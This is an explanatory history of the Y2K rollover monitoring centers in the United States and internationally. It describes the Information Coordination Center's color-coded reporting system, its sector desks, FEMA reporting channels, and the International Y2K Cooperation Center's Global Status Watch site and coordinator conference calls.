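# Y2K rollover command centers and real-time cross-border status monitoring

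## Why governments wanted a live picture of the date change

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s repairing it. As the date approached, governments also opened temporary command centers, where staff collected live reports on whether electricity, telephones, banks and transport were still working. The centers covered the rollover, meaning the moment when a place's clocks passed from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000 and, more loosely, the days around it. In Washington, the Information Coordination Center (ICC) did this job for the US government. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC), a small body funded by the World Bank, linked officials across countries. Y2K is one of the few cases in which many governments watched for computer failures at the same time, so it is relevant to what monitoring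 AI systems for failures would require today.

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved scarce storage space by writing years with two digits, so that 1966 became 66, and later systems were built on their code, as Koskinen (2020), who ran the White House's Y2K work, recalled. A machine that stores only two digits cannot tell 2000 from 1900, which causes errors in anything that calculates an age, compares two dates or sorts by date. In July 1998, Koskinen told reporters that officials in Washington State had set the clock forward on some large construction equipment and found that it would not start, because its electronics calculated that 98 years had passed since its last maintenance instead of two (*Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998).

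President Clinton's executive order *Year 2000 Conversion* (White House, 1998), issued on 4 February 1998, created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Every executive department had to send a representative with the authority to commit its resources. The order made the council's chair the administration's chief spokesperson on Y2K at home and abroad, and it required agencies to cooperate with the private operators of power, banking, telephone, transport and health systems. John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, became chair. He brought in independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, and the council picked out 25 areas outside the federal government, from electricity to pharmaceuticals, where computer failures would hurt the country. In each area, a federal agency shared the work with the industry's own national groups. At first the council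 tracked who had started repairs and who was late. A second order on 14 June 1999 (White House, 1999) added the Information Coordination Center (ICC) to track which systems were working.

### Why repair was not enough

Changing a date field was easy, but finding all of them was hard. Nunno (1999), in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for the US Congress, described organizations reading through millions of lines of code, some in languages that few programmers still knew and some without surviving source files. They then had to test each repaired program together with every program it exchanged data with. A repaired system could still go wrong if an unrepaired one, perhaps in another country, sent it bad dates.

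By November 1999 Koskinen was telling Congress that the big systems were ready, including 99 percent of the electricity supply and 99.6 percent of banks. In the same testimony, he warned that "no amount of testing can ensure perfection" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). A few federal agencies had met minor date faults when their fiscal year 2000 began on 1 October, some of them in systems they had already fixed and tested. On 30 December the Federal Aviation Administration began a rush repair of a newly discovered fault at its 21 en route air traffic control centers, according to Nextgov's *Air traffic control rolls through Zulu time* (1999). The union for the technicians who maintain the equipment said that the fault could make controllers lose flight data from their screens.

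Nobody knew how many hardware faults there were, either. Billions of small chips controlled refineries, lifts and hospital equipment, and in mid-1998 Koskinen was quoting estimates that one or two percent of them had a date problem. At two percent, a single year's shipment of five billion chips would contain 100 million bad ones. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower than the projections of a year earlier. The White House had ordered the ICC before those results came in, so officials were working with the higher estimates when they decided to pay for live monitoring.

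Governments also needed to know quickly where the damage was worst because there might be too little help to go around. Most disasters hit a limited area, and people outside it can send crews, generators and money. Koskinen called Y2K a management challenge that affected "everybody all at once, all over the world" (Gregson, 1999, *White House Prepares for Jan. 1 Problems Not Y2K-Related*). Engineers use the term correlated failure when many systems fail at about the same time because they share a cause. Bruce McConnell, who directed the IY2KCC, warned the Senate that Y2K could put normal aid between countries under heavy stress, and Washington advised state and local governments to be ready to cope alone, at least at first.

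### Midnight moved west

The date change also came with a timetable, which Koskinen described as the one advantage of the problem. New Zealand was the first industrialized country to reach 2000, at 6 a.m. Washington time on 31 December. ATM Marketplace's *Info center on alert for Y2K glitches* (1999) described federal officials preparing to watch the rollover there at that hour, with Australia following two hours later. Wolf's Reuters report, *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* (1999), put the gap between New Zealand and the US east coast at 17 hours. It was 18, because in December New Zealand was 13 hours ahead of Greenwich and Washington was five hours behind.

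The table gives the notice that a failure at midnight in one place could have given to places further west.

| Clocks reach 2000 in | Washington time | Notice for London | Notice for Washington | Notice for Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington | 6 a.m., 31 December | 13 hours | 18 hours | 21 hours |
| Sydney | 8 a.m. | 11 hours | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Tokyo | 10 a.m. | 9 hours | 14 hours | 17 hours |
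| Moscow | 4 p.m. | 3 hours | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| London | 7 p.m. | none | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Washington | midnight | none | none | 3 hours |

There was a precedent for date faults appearing in one time zone after another. In 1996 the computers at the Comalco aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because their software had not allowed for the leap year. Two hours later an identical plant in Hobart, Australia, failed in the same way, as Clare Pinder, the head of New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Wolf. Hobart is two hours behind New Zealand in summer. A phone call to someone in Hobart who understood the warning might have prevented the second failure.

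Eighteen hours is too short to search a large program for bad dates, but long enough to call in staff, switch a plant to manual control or talk to an engineer who has already met the fault. Australia and Japan had chosen electricity experts who could talk others through a repair by telephone. Officials in New Zealand worried that everyone would call at once with the same question and overload the country's telephone circuits. A shared picture that anyone could consult without calling Wellington was partly a way to protect New Zealand from this. Koskinen had also told Pacific governments, in USINFO's *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium*, that they should use their existing communication networks to pass information along as the date change went around the world.

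Earlier time zones could give somewhat less warning than the table suggests, because many computers ignore local time and run on Greenwich time, which aviators call Zulu time. These include air traffic control systems and those of many airlines, which reached 2000 at 7 p.m. on December 31 in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Chief to Fly Into New Century* (1999). Such systems changed date at the same moment everywhere, so watching New Zealand could not show other countries in advance how theirs would behave.

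A quiet night in the east was also limited evidence that systems further west would work. An American utility could learn from it only if the eastern country used similar equipment, and much of the world did not. Koskinen said in an interview in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) that many power and telephone systems turned out to run on manual or analog controls, so the date change could disrupt little in them. Other faults would not appear until the first billing or payroll run of the year, or until 29 February, which some programmers had left out because they wrongly assumed 2000 was not a leap year.

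### Blame for ordinary failures

Koskinen also wanted a live picture so that ordinary failures would not be mistaken for Y2K problems, a risk that would have remained even if every date fault had been repaired. Things break every day, and he told a telecommunications advisory council in August 1999 that anything that broke on 1 January "will be assumed to be Y2K problems". The White House center would therefore evaluate failures as they happened and tell the public which ones had nothing to do with the date.

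In December the White House tried to prepare people by publishing how often ordinary systems fail. Computerworld's *Y2K* (2000) collected figures of this kind from the council and others:

- Between 1 and 2 percent of the 227,000 cash machines in the United States were broken or empty at any given moment, which is roughly 2,300 to 4,500 machines.
- One credit card transaction in ten failed, counting customers' own mistakes and exceeded limits.
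- Somewhere in the country, the public telephone network lost its connection to a 911 emergency center nearly every week.
- Pipelines carrying gas and other hazardous materials had averaged 16 reportable disruptions between 31 December and 3 January.
- Large telephone outages had averaged 41 between January and March, or nearly one every two days.

Even without any date faults, the New Year weekend would probably bring a big telephone outage, a string of pipeline incidents and thousands of broken cash machines. Officials feared how people would react if they mistook these for Y2K failures. "In the absence of information, markets will assume the worst," McConnell said. The Federal Reserve had raised the cash held in government vaults from $150 billion to $200 billion in case customers rushed to withdraw money, and a few television pictures of empty cash machines might have been enough to start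 a rush.

Howard pointed out in an article on the White House figures that some failures could take weeks of study before anyone could attribute them to Y2K or rule it out, but the center had to brief reporters twice a day. It could count failures within a few hours. Four thousand cash machines out of service was normal for a Friday, while forty thousand would be abnormal, whatever the cause of each outage. Counting also got around an awkwardness in Koskinen's position, since he would both announce which failures were Y2K and take the blame for them. At his first press interview, he had called the post the greatest bag-holder job in the world. Outsiders could check a published failure rate more easily than a ruling on a single power cut.

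### Reporting channels and their rules

Both the early warning and the counting depended on a flow of reports that did not exist in early 1999. The government had roughly 15 emergency operations centers in separate agencies. According to Dorobek's *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action*, Koskinen said that none of them could gather information on how systems were running across federal, state, local and tribal governments, private industry and foreign countries. Peter Kind, the retired Army general who directed the ICC, said in Route Fifty's *Y2K center director calls its closing lost opportunity* (2000) that when he joined the council's work in March 1999, there was little coordination among government organizations and little attempt to monitor the rest of the world. The Senate committee observed that police, military and intelligence agencies were used to reporting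 incidents as they happened, but that the other bodies feeding the ICC typically were not.

The council wanted situational awareness, meaning a shared, current and checked picture of what was working and what was not. For example, an official who saw a television report that the lights were out in Wellington could check it against a page, shared with colleagues in Tokyo and London, showing that New Zealand's grid operator had reported normal supply ten minutes earlier. In Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* (1999), Koskinen said that when a president asks what is happening, he means "everywhere in the world at one time".

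To build such a picture, officials had to set a reporting threshold, the point at which a problem is bad enough that it must be reported. The telephone figure above counts only outages that affected at least 30,000 customers for at least 30 minutes, so a town of 20,000 could lose its phones all day without being counted. The ICC had the same difficulty defining "normal". Because some computers are always down, Koskinen wanted "normal" to mean that systems were running within acceptable limits, and with the rollover only weeks away the center was still working out what those limits were.

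Officials also had to decide how to interpret a missing report. Under exception-based reporting, a service counts as normal unless someone reports a problem. According to the Senate committee, the ICC's online system worked this way. Each sector started the night at a presumed "green", and contributors reported incidents that might change it. Positive reporting requires a report even when nothing is wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in Eastern United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) announced that by 1:15 a.m. on 1 January all 60 nuclear power plants in the eastern United States had told the regulator that they had come through safely. Because the regulator knew there were 60 plants, it would have noticed a missing report at once.

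Positive reporting, in which sites report even when nothing is wrong, generates a lot of traffic. According to the National Communications System, an emergency radio network with 312 stations on standby sent its coordinators more than 1,150 reports over the rollover just to confirm that stations were available. Asking the same of every bank, hospital and water company would have overwhelmed a center of about 200 people, and Koskinen was already saying he expected more information than the government had ever handled. Exception-based reporting, in which sites report only problems, kept the volume down. It had a particular weakness that night, because a power station that reported nothing might have been running normally or might have lost its telephone line to a Y2K fault.

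## Building the US Information Coordination Center, June to December 1999

Koskinen picked Peter Kind to direct the ICC before the center formally existed. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion announced the appointment on 23 April 1999, and Clinton signed the order setting up the center on 14 June. In the early 1990s Kind had directed the Army's information systems for command, control and communications. At the ICC he had less than six months to get a budget, recruit a staff and organize a flow of reports. In August about 20 people worked for him on the upper floors of a former Secret Service building near the White House, where, according to Dorobek, the office nameplates were still sheets of printed paper.

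In the White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), Clinton placed the center in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. He let Koskinen choose the director. The ICC was to prepare ways for government and the main private industries to share information, and to coordinate agencies' assessments of any Y2K emergency, at home or abroad, that could hurt US interests. Its staff would be officials on loan from the agencies and people it hired directly or by contract.

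### A late start and a disputed price

On 5 May, Senators Fred Thompson and Robert Bennett wrote to Clinton to ask what Kind's center was doing, and the reply did not satisfy Thompson. According to Government Executive's *Senators say Y2K crisis center is moving too slowly* (1999), he complained in June that the ICC had filled only 15 of its 40 posts with fewer than 200 days before the rollover. He also wanted to know who would coordinate the technical teams that fixed problems. Jack Gribben, the council's spokesman, answered that agencies would lend many of the staff, "so it's not as if we're putting ads in the newspaper".

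At a July hearing, Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, also questioned the expense, asking whether spending $40 million to $50 million "for such a brief period is wise", as Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* reported. The ICC was in full operation for only 11 days around the New Year, apart from a short reopening for 29 February, though federal agencies kept sending it daily e-mails until 31 January. Spread over the 11 days, the cost was between $3.6 million and $4.5 million a day.

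Koskinen replied that computer systems would remain open to attack long after the date change. He was working with Richard Clarke, who coordinated infrastructure protection at the National Security Council, and the council would use what the ICC learned in a wider plan to defend computer networks. This did not commit anyone to keeping the center open. *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000) reports that Sally Katzen of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later said the plan from the beginning was to close it after the leap-year date.

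Federal agencies expected to spend $8.38 billion on Y2K between 1996 and 2000, according to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), and the ICC's budget equaled about half of one percent of that. When the White House showed reporters the center in November, CBS News' *Is The World Ready For Y2K?* put the center's cost at $40 million, while Route Fifty put it at $50 million.

### A center without authority

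Under Clinton's order, the ICC could, if necessary, help agencies with "reconstitution", or restoring crashed systems. But Koskinen told the Senate in July that the center would not make decisions or help restore computers. The federal agency responsible for each industry would do that with the industry's associations, and the National Security Council and the State Department would have teams for problems outside any one agency's responsibility.

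Navy Commander Randy Lovdahl, the Defense Department's main representative at the ICC, explained the same rule to Stone (1999) in *DoD Helps Governmentwide Preparations for Y2K Main Event*. He said departments would solve their problems "at the lowest possible level" while the center monitored the overall situation and passed information to people who could act on it.

OMB reported in December that agencies had named duty officers for the New Year weekend to make top-level decisions and work with the ICC. If the center's staff saw power failing in several states, they could tell the Energy Department's duty officer, who could decide how to respond. For a larger emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could form a catastrophic disaster response group, as it did for hurricanes, and that group could use the ICC's information.

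This arrangement kept the ICC from becoming a second chain of command alongside the ones that agencies already used in disasters. It may also have helped politically, because a center with no powers was easier to defend against a rumor that the government would use the date change to take control of key institutions. Koskinen denied that rumor before Congress in November, according to the text that International Information Programs published.

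The drawback was that the ICC could not issue orders itself, which added a step between seeing a problem and acting on it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought the center had partly made up for this because many high-ranking agency officials worked there during the rollover and could have settled matters face to face in a national crisis.

### How the reporting system worked

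The ICC's main tool was the Information Collection and Reporting System (ICRS), an unclassified online system for status reports. An ICC contractor wrote the software under Kind, and a FEMA official later remembered the work taking a few weeks. Willemssen (2000), of the General Accounting Office, described the system to Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* a few weeks after the rollover. Staff from his office, Congress's audit agency, had observed the ICC's reporting.

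Each user logged on with a password and opened input screens made for their organization. The Energy Department, for example, reported on its own computers and buildings and on the country's supply of electricity, oil and gas. Kind had built the system around a database and fixed the questions in advance, so users could fill in a form instead of being interviewed.

The user then gave each item a color:

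- Green meant that operations were still normal, even if something had gone wrong.
- Yellow meant that an incident had reduced capacity, capability or service.
- Red meant that an incident had significantly reduced capacity.

Each reporting organization chose its own color. It had to count every incident, whether or not a date fault had caused it, which suited an office that wanted to compare the night's failures with ordinary ones. The definitions included no numbers, so a telephone company and a county clerk each had to decide what "significantly" meant, and two red reports might have described very different losses. Kind encouraged people to use the space for remarks below the color to describe other important Y2K incidents that had not changed their status.

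Everyone had to report twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and also whenever their status changed significantly. An agency or state that kept to the schedule would have filed 22 reports over those 11 days even if nothing went wrong, and FEMA staff contacted any state that missed one. So the ICRS was not purely exception-based, although the Senate committee described it that way. But states had no general duty to hear from each of their water plants or hospitals, so a state's green status could be based partly on the absence of reported problems.

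Kind told Dorobek in August that he wanted to send reports out automatically. Each agency would say beforehand what data it needed, and once a report had been approved, the system would deliver it to all of them at once. Otherwise ICC staff would have had to read and forward each report. He also planned for a network failure. Organizations could report by telephone or fax, and in the worst case they could use FEMA's emergency network. He would not give technical details because he worried about espionage.

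### Where the reports came from

Twenty-two of the 24 largest federal departments and agencies filed through the ICRS. The Defense Department could not put its status on an unclassified system, so it sent reports over a secured line to a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a protected room at the ICC for handling intelligence. The State Department reported orally and let ICC staff use its Weathervane system in the same room to read each embassy's assessment of its host country.

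Koskinen described Weathervane as a users' report on whether services such as power and telephones had problems. Diplomats could see that the power was out, but they could not check with all of a country's private suppliers, as American agencies could at home. The ICC also received foreign reports from the Transportation Department, industry groups and Global Status Watch, the website where other governments posted their own status.

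FEMA collected the news from American states. It was still creating its system for monitoring communities in September, according to Route Fifty's *State, local governments warned they'll have to fend for themselves* (1999). By 28 December, emergency operations centers were open in all 50 states and five territories, with FEMA staff in each. The agency used about 800 employees over the rollover. Lacy Suiter, who was in charge of FEMA's response and recovery work, told emergency managers in an online forum on 5 January that the FEMA desk at the ICC had needed 27 people (*Y2K After Action*, 2000).

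FEMA collected the states' reports through its ten Regional Operations Centers, which it normally opened for hurricanes and similar disasters. Staff at each center read the reports from their region, requested any that were missing, wrote a regional report and joined a daily conference call with FEMA headquarters, which wrote a national summary. States reported separately on federally funded programs they ran, such as food stamps and unemployment insurance.

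Each state could collect reports from its towns and counties through its own system or give local officials ICRS passwords so they could file directly. According to the ICC, about 750 localities in 37 states and territories filed ICRS reports on or after 1 January. The country has more than 3,000 counties, plus its cities and towns, so most local reports could reach Washington only through a state summary. Information also went mostly from local to higher levels of government. One local official told Suiter he would have liked to see the status of neighboring counties. Another, in Rutherford County, said the ICC's approach had led more than 30 agencies, including utilities and surrounding counties, to join a local version of the system, which they wanted to keep.

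Private industry reported through organizations that the council called National Information Centers. Most were existing trade associations, and each worked with a lead federal organization.

| Sector | Lead federal organization | National Information Center |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Department of Energy | North American Electric Reliability Council |
| Oil | Department of Energy | American Petroleum Institute |
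| Natural gas | Department of Energy | American Gas Association; Interstate Natural Gas Association of America |
| Airlines | Department of Transportation | Air Transport Association |
| Telecommunications | National Communications System | Network Reliability and Interoperability Council |
| Financial services | Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities Industry Association |
| Pharmaceuticals | Department of Health and Human Services | National Pharmaceutical Alliance; National Association of Chain Drug Stores |
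| Computer security | ICC | Cyber Assurance National Information Center |
| Retail | ICC | National Retail Federation |

The energy groups worked most closely with the government. Their representatives sat in the Energy Department's emergency center, where they followed reports from the field and analyzed the effects. The electricity council also filed separate reports in the ICRS on individual power organizations, so the ICC could compare two accounts of the grid.

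Computer security had no single trade association, so volunteers set up a center with help from Mitre, a nonprofit engineering firm that works for the government. Computerworld's *Internet Y2K monitoring plans outlined* described how the center would put system administrators in touch with security companies if something unusual appeared. One of the groups involved, an organization of internet service providers, planned a conference call starting at 6 a.m. Washington time on 31 December and lasting more than 24 hours. It called the operation "Silent Night" because members hoped to report every half hour that all was well. They would also share a web-based log of faults so that operators further west with the same equipment could start repairs early.

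Companies took part voluntarily, and the federal government could not compel them to report every incident. Water systems, hospitals and railways had no National Information Center, so the ICC relied on what local governments and federal agencies could find out about them.

### The desks

Koskinen, Kind and other senior officials would work in a glass-walled room at the center of the ICC, with television screens along one wall and 16 desks in a rectangle. Outside it, groups of desks served the different sectors, each with a flat screen and a small camera for video calls. The staff grew from about 20 in August to about 30 by late autumn. The council estimated that 175 to 200 people worked there during the rollover, including contractors who looked after the data systems.

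The ICC divided its work into 24 sectors and put one or more federal organizations in charge of each. The Federal Reserve Board handled financial services and the Department of Energy handled energy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled drinking water, wastewater and chemical manufacturing, and it shared hazardous materials with the Coast Guard. Some sectors, such as federal benefit payments under the Social Security Administration, had little to do with physical services.

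Sector staff compared the incoming ICRS reports with information from their own agencies and the news. When an internet site carried a story about a faulty hospital dispensing system, for example, the health department's representative asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and it found that the story was false. Staff also passed information to the agencies. Lovdahl, who was going to work the night shift, planned to warn the Pentagon if he saw power cuts spreading near American bases overseas.

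Each sector wrote regular summaries for Koskinen, who used them in his press briefings. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that the ICC operated continuously from 30 December to 3 January. It was due to open only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on 28 and 29 December.

### One failure on its way to Washington

Suppose a county water plant serves 30,000 people in a state of five million. On the morning of Saturday 1 January, its staff test the billing program and find that it dates every bill 1900. Water is still flowing, so the county reports green and mentions the fault in the remarks. A cautious official could argue for yellow, which covers a loss of "capability", because the county cannot bill its customers. State officials read the report, see no effect on the public and keep the state's status green, and the levels above also stay green.

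At 2 p.m. the plant's pumps stop. Water in the storage tanks keeps most taps running, but pressure drops in the higher parts of the county, and the county changes its status to yellow without waiting for the next scheduled report. By evening the tanks are empty and the county changes its status to red. If the county has an ICRS password, it enters these changes directly. Otherwise it reports them to the state's emergency operations center, which has to pass them on.

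The state now has to choose its own color, and with one county without water, or 0.6 percent of its population, it might pick either green or yellow. It sends water tankers and can ask FEMA for more help through the federal staff in its operations center. FEMA's regional center checks the state's report and writes a combined one for several states, in which a single county hardly counts. In Washington, staff at the drinking water desk under the EPA hear of the failure from the ICRS, their own agency or television. They call to find out what stopped the pumps and whether other plants use the same controller. They do not send an engineer, because the county, the state and the agencies are responsible for repairs.

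Koskinen can then tell reporters at his next press briefing that one county has lost its water, that tankers are on the way, and that nobody yet knows whether a date fault was the cause. The colors below follow from the ICRS definitions, though each level would have had to make its own judgment.

| Level | Billing program fails | Pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| County | Green, with a remark | Yellow as pressure falls, then red |
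| State | Green | Green or yellow |
| FEMA region | Green | Probably green |
| Drinking water desk at the ICC | Green | Green, with the failure in its summary |
| Press briefing | Probably no mention | Green nationally, with one local failure |

This is a sensible way to treat one broken plant, since a president who asks about the nation's water does not need to see a red status for a fault affecting 30,000 people. It works less well if 12 counties in 12 states lose their pumps because they all bought the same controller. Every state might still choose green, and the national color would not change. People would notice the common cause only if someone at the drinking water desk compared the 12 remarks, or if the 12 plants called the same manufacturer. Kind said afterwards that use of the remarks space was "mixed". Some organizations wrote a great deal about minor faults, while others had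 nothing to report or chose not to elaborate.

### Testing the system

In August, Kind planned to test the system in October and November, and in December if necessary. The ICC practiced gathering information from federal agencies in a limited exercise around 9 September 1999, a date that worried programmers because some old software used a row of nines as a signal to stop.

By the time the White House was showing journalists around, the center had run two further tests, one internal and one with the agencies. Koskinen admitted to some "glitches", including faults in how the system routed information. Some agency officials also told Route Fifty that filing a report took longer than they had expected. The delay mattered because staff would have the least time to fill in forms during the busiest moments of the rollover.

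The ICC scheduled the full stress test for the first week of December, according to Nextgov's *Center gives global view of Y2K problems* (1999). That was less than four weeks before the rollover, and state and local employees were still learning to use the software in mid-November. The Senate committee later recorded that the ICRS also had problems during the December exercises, but it judged that the ICC had done its job.

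None of the tests reached the load a national emergency could have produced. On 5 January an emergency manager asked Suiter how anyone could know the ICRS would work under stress, since so little had gone wrong. Suiter answered that the stress tests had never involved all fifty states reporting at the same time, and that if they had, the system would have jammed. He thought this was unlikely. The designers had expected state and regional officials to deal with most problems themselves and to pass on only what Washington needed.

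That would have been a good defense if the failures had been scattered, as they are in an ordinary week. Time zones would also have spread the states' first reports over several hours. But the ICC existed to watch for correlated failure, in which all fifty states would have had urgent news on the same day.

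## National centers abroad and the International Y2K Cooperation Center

The ICC relied on American embassies and voluntary reports from other governments for news from abroad. At the end of 1998, many governments had no one who could have given it much information. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the UN's Working Group on Informatics, which had dealt with the date problem since 1996. He realized in 1998 that few member states were discussing the problem with their neighbors, so he called a one-day meeting in New York for 11 December and gave governments eight weeks' notice. CIO magazine noted that the UN usually needs one or two years to arrange a conference of that breadth. About 120 countries, nearly two-thirds of the UN's members, attended.

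According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, Koskinen later said that probably half of the delegates had not been sure why they were there. Many had only just become national coordinators, the officials responsible for their country's Y2K work and for reporting on it abroad. Much of the program was basic advice on testing and contingency plans. In a closed session, a representative of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, read out a list of countries that had ignored its surveys on air traffic control.

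The most useful thing the delegates took home was probably a directory of the coordinators' contact details. It let the coordinator in Uruguay telephone the one in Chile without going through two foreign ministries. "We don't have time for the normal diplomatic procedures," Koskinen said.

### Between the UN and the World Bank

The coordinators wanted a central office to connect their efforts, and the IY2KCC opened in Washington in February 1999, about two months after the meeting. Kamal's working group let it use the UN's name, and the World Bank paid for it. Several governments and the World Information Technology Services Alliance, a federation of computer industry associations, gave help in kind. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) stressed that it was "never an official arm" of either the UN or the Bank. McConnell, its director, could approach governments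 with the backing of both organizations without waiting for either one's committees.

The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), a review of the country's Y2K work, gives the Americans much of the credit for this arrangement because they saw that donations to the World Bank would not be enough and quickly put senior people in place. It says the center worked by consensus and could skip the usual procedures "because it was thought that no precedent would be set". Governments had little reason to worry about precedent, since the center was due to close on 1 March 2000.

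The center's budget was $1 million, according to *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, or about one-fortieth of the lowest reported cost of the ICC. It could be this small because others paid for most of the work. Britain had given £10 million to infoDev, the World Bank program that financed the center and also helped developing countries with their repairs. Britain's health service supplied a team from NHS Estates, its buildings and equipment agency. The team visited 13 countries to check their preparations and worked for the center over the rollover. The center sent a bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents and supported 45 conferences in eight regions. A steering committee of 11 countries helped it prepare a second UN meeting in June 1999, to which more than 170 countries sent delegates.

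The arrangement that let the center move quickly also left it with no power over anyone. It could not order a country to report, and when something needed public money, it had to go back to formal institutions, some of which were slow. By late 1999, people working on Y2K had adopted a practice they called "pushing on any open door", in which they asked an institution for help once and went elsewhere if it showed little interest. This saved time, but the least interested governments must have received the least attention.

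As a treaty organization, ICAO could hint at official sanctions against countries that did not answer its surveys. But it did not give the public access to its website on airport and airline readiness until December 1999, and the UK Government blamed this delay for some of the scare stories about air travel. The European Union, which had far more money and authority than McConnell, did not set up a high-level interdepartmental group on Y2K problems until June 1999.

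Informality may also have made it easier for governments hostile to one another to take part. Olivia Bosch, a security researcher and an independent reviewer of the center's final report, observed that countries cooperated on monitoring the rollover despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir (Bosch (2017), in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation on Information Infrastructure*). A news report from New Year's Eve, *World Checking In* (1999), lists India and Pakistan, as well as China and Taiwan, among the first countries to send the center their status. Taiwan was not a UN member, so a formal UN reporting system would probably have had trouble including it.

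### Global Status Watch

In April 1999, Koskinen proposed to Pacific governments a way to avoid the flood of telephone calls that New Zealand feared. According to USINFO's transcript, he suggested "one-stop shopping", in which each country would make one sector-by-sector report for everyone to read.

An audience member asked whether television would tell people what was happening anyway. Koskinen agreed, and thought this was a reason to act, because without a shared report everyone would have to live with whatever CNN found interesting. If New Zealand had a fault specific to its own equipment, viewers elsewhere might think the same thing was about to happen to them.

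The IY2KCC's answer was Global Status Watch, a public website with the same form for every country. Howard described the plan shortly before it opened. The center expected updates on 190 countries, and the national coordinator of each would enter a color for eight sectors:

- energy
- communications
- finance
- air, land and sea transport
- health
- government services
- customs and immigration
- food and water

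Global Status Watch used nearly the same green, yellow and red codes as the ICC. Anyone with an internet connection could read it, whereas American agencies and states filed their reports behind a password. The site was due to open on 29 December, and countries reported both before and after the date change, so visitors could see whether a yellow code was new. If a Y2K fault cut off a country's internet connection, its coordinator could report by telephone or fax.

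The center also had to plan for a rush of visitors, which could have overloaded New Zealand's website, as officials feared would happen to its telephones. It agreed to redirect people from the New Zealand page to copies on servers in the United States and Europe.

With 190 countries and eight sectors, there were 1,520 color-coded statuses. Anyone could compare energy in Fiji with energy in Finland, which had not been possible before. But each status covered a whole country, so India's coordinator might have reported green during a blackout in one state that affected more people than live in New Zealand. The eight sectors also left out manufacturing. A coordinator would have had no status to change for a fault like the leap-year failure at the aluminium smelters in New Zealand and Tasmania, the best-known precedent for a date fault that moved west.

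The center let coordinators grade their own countries because it believed that they knew the most and had the most to lose from being wrong. If an official promised that the power would stay on and it failed, the public would blame that official. Some outside analysts suspected that officials would instead give the most favorable account they could to keep people calm. Readers could not tell from the site which view was right, because it published what the coordinators entered and no inspectors checked the entries.

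The center also could not send help, so it relied on regional networks in which specialists in a sector could compare faults and repairs. For a disaster too big for one country, it had arranged a standby group of the G8 countries, other donors, the UN's emergency coordinator, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

### The coordinators' conference calls

A color showed that a service had a problem but not what had caused it or how long it would last. Coordinators could ask each other about this on conference calls. The log in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Y2K Situation in Japan Update* (2000) lists five calls. Converted from Tokyo to Washington time, the first three were at 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. on 31 December and 7 a.m. on 1 January. The first was nine hours after midnight in New Zealand, and by the third, every country had passed midnight. The last two were on 3 and 4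 January, when offices were reopening.

*IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the last conference call held by the center, which many participants called the IYCC. Coordinators from ten countries took part: Japan, South Korea, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Iceland, Morocco, the United Kingdom, Chile, the United States and Mexico. Representatives of the European Commission, the World Bank, the UN and the energy sector also joined. McConnell began by asking whether anyone had a serious or interesting problem. He then summarized the information received through Global Status Watch, and the participants reported in turn.

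McConnell mentioned two faults on that call. A temperature gauge had failed at an aluminium facility in Venezuela, so staff were running the process by hand. In Rwanda the customs system had failed, and officials expected to work manually until March. The website had no sector for industrial faults like the Venezuelan one. A trucking company in Uganda could not have learned from a yellow or red status for Rwandan customs that the delays could last for two months.

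On 4 January the group also agreed on a public statement for the steering committee, after some discussion of whether to say that countries could now "relax" their monitoring. Ten coordinators could do this in one call, which would not have been possible with all 170, so most countries depended on the website, the bulletins and their regional contacts.

A fault in a kidney dialysis machine shows why the center needed people as well as a website. According to International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000), someone in Scotland noticed on Saturday 1 January that the machine's automatic disinfection was not working properly, which could spread infection between patients. A company based in Sweden made the machine, so hospitals in many countries might have had one. The NHS Estates team at the center picked up the report, and the center alerted its contacts around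 the world on 2 January.

On the call two days later, the British coordinator said that the fault did not appear to be a Y2K problem after all. Hospitals with the same machine would still have wanted the warning. Britain could properly have reported its health sector as green all weekend, because one faulty model does not reduce a country's hospital capacity. A nurse in another country who checked only the website would then not have learned about the fault.

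### Who had to report at home

On the same call, Japan's national coordinator, Kaoru Ishikawa, said that institutions in even the most remote parts of Japan had to report any glitch that could be related to Y2K, and asked what the others had done. McConnell replied that most other countries had probably asked only for serious faults to be reported to the national government, and that Japan might have had the most comprehensive system.

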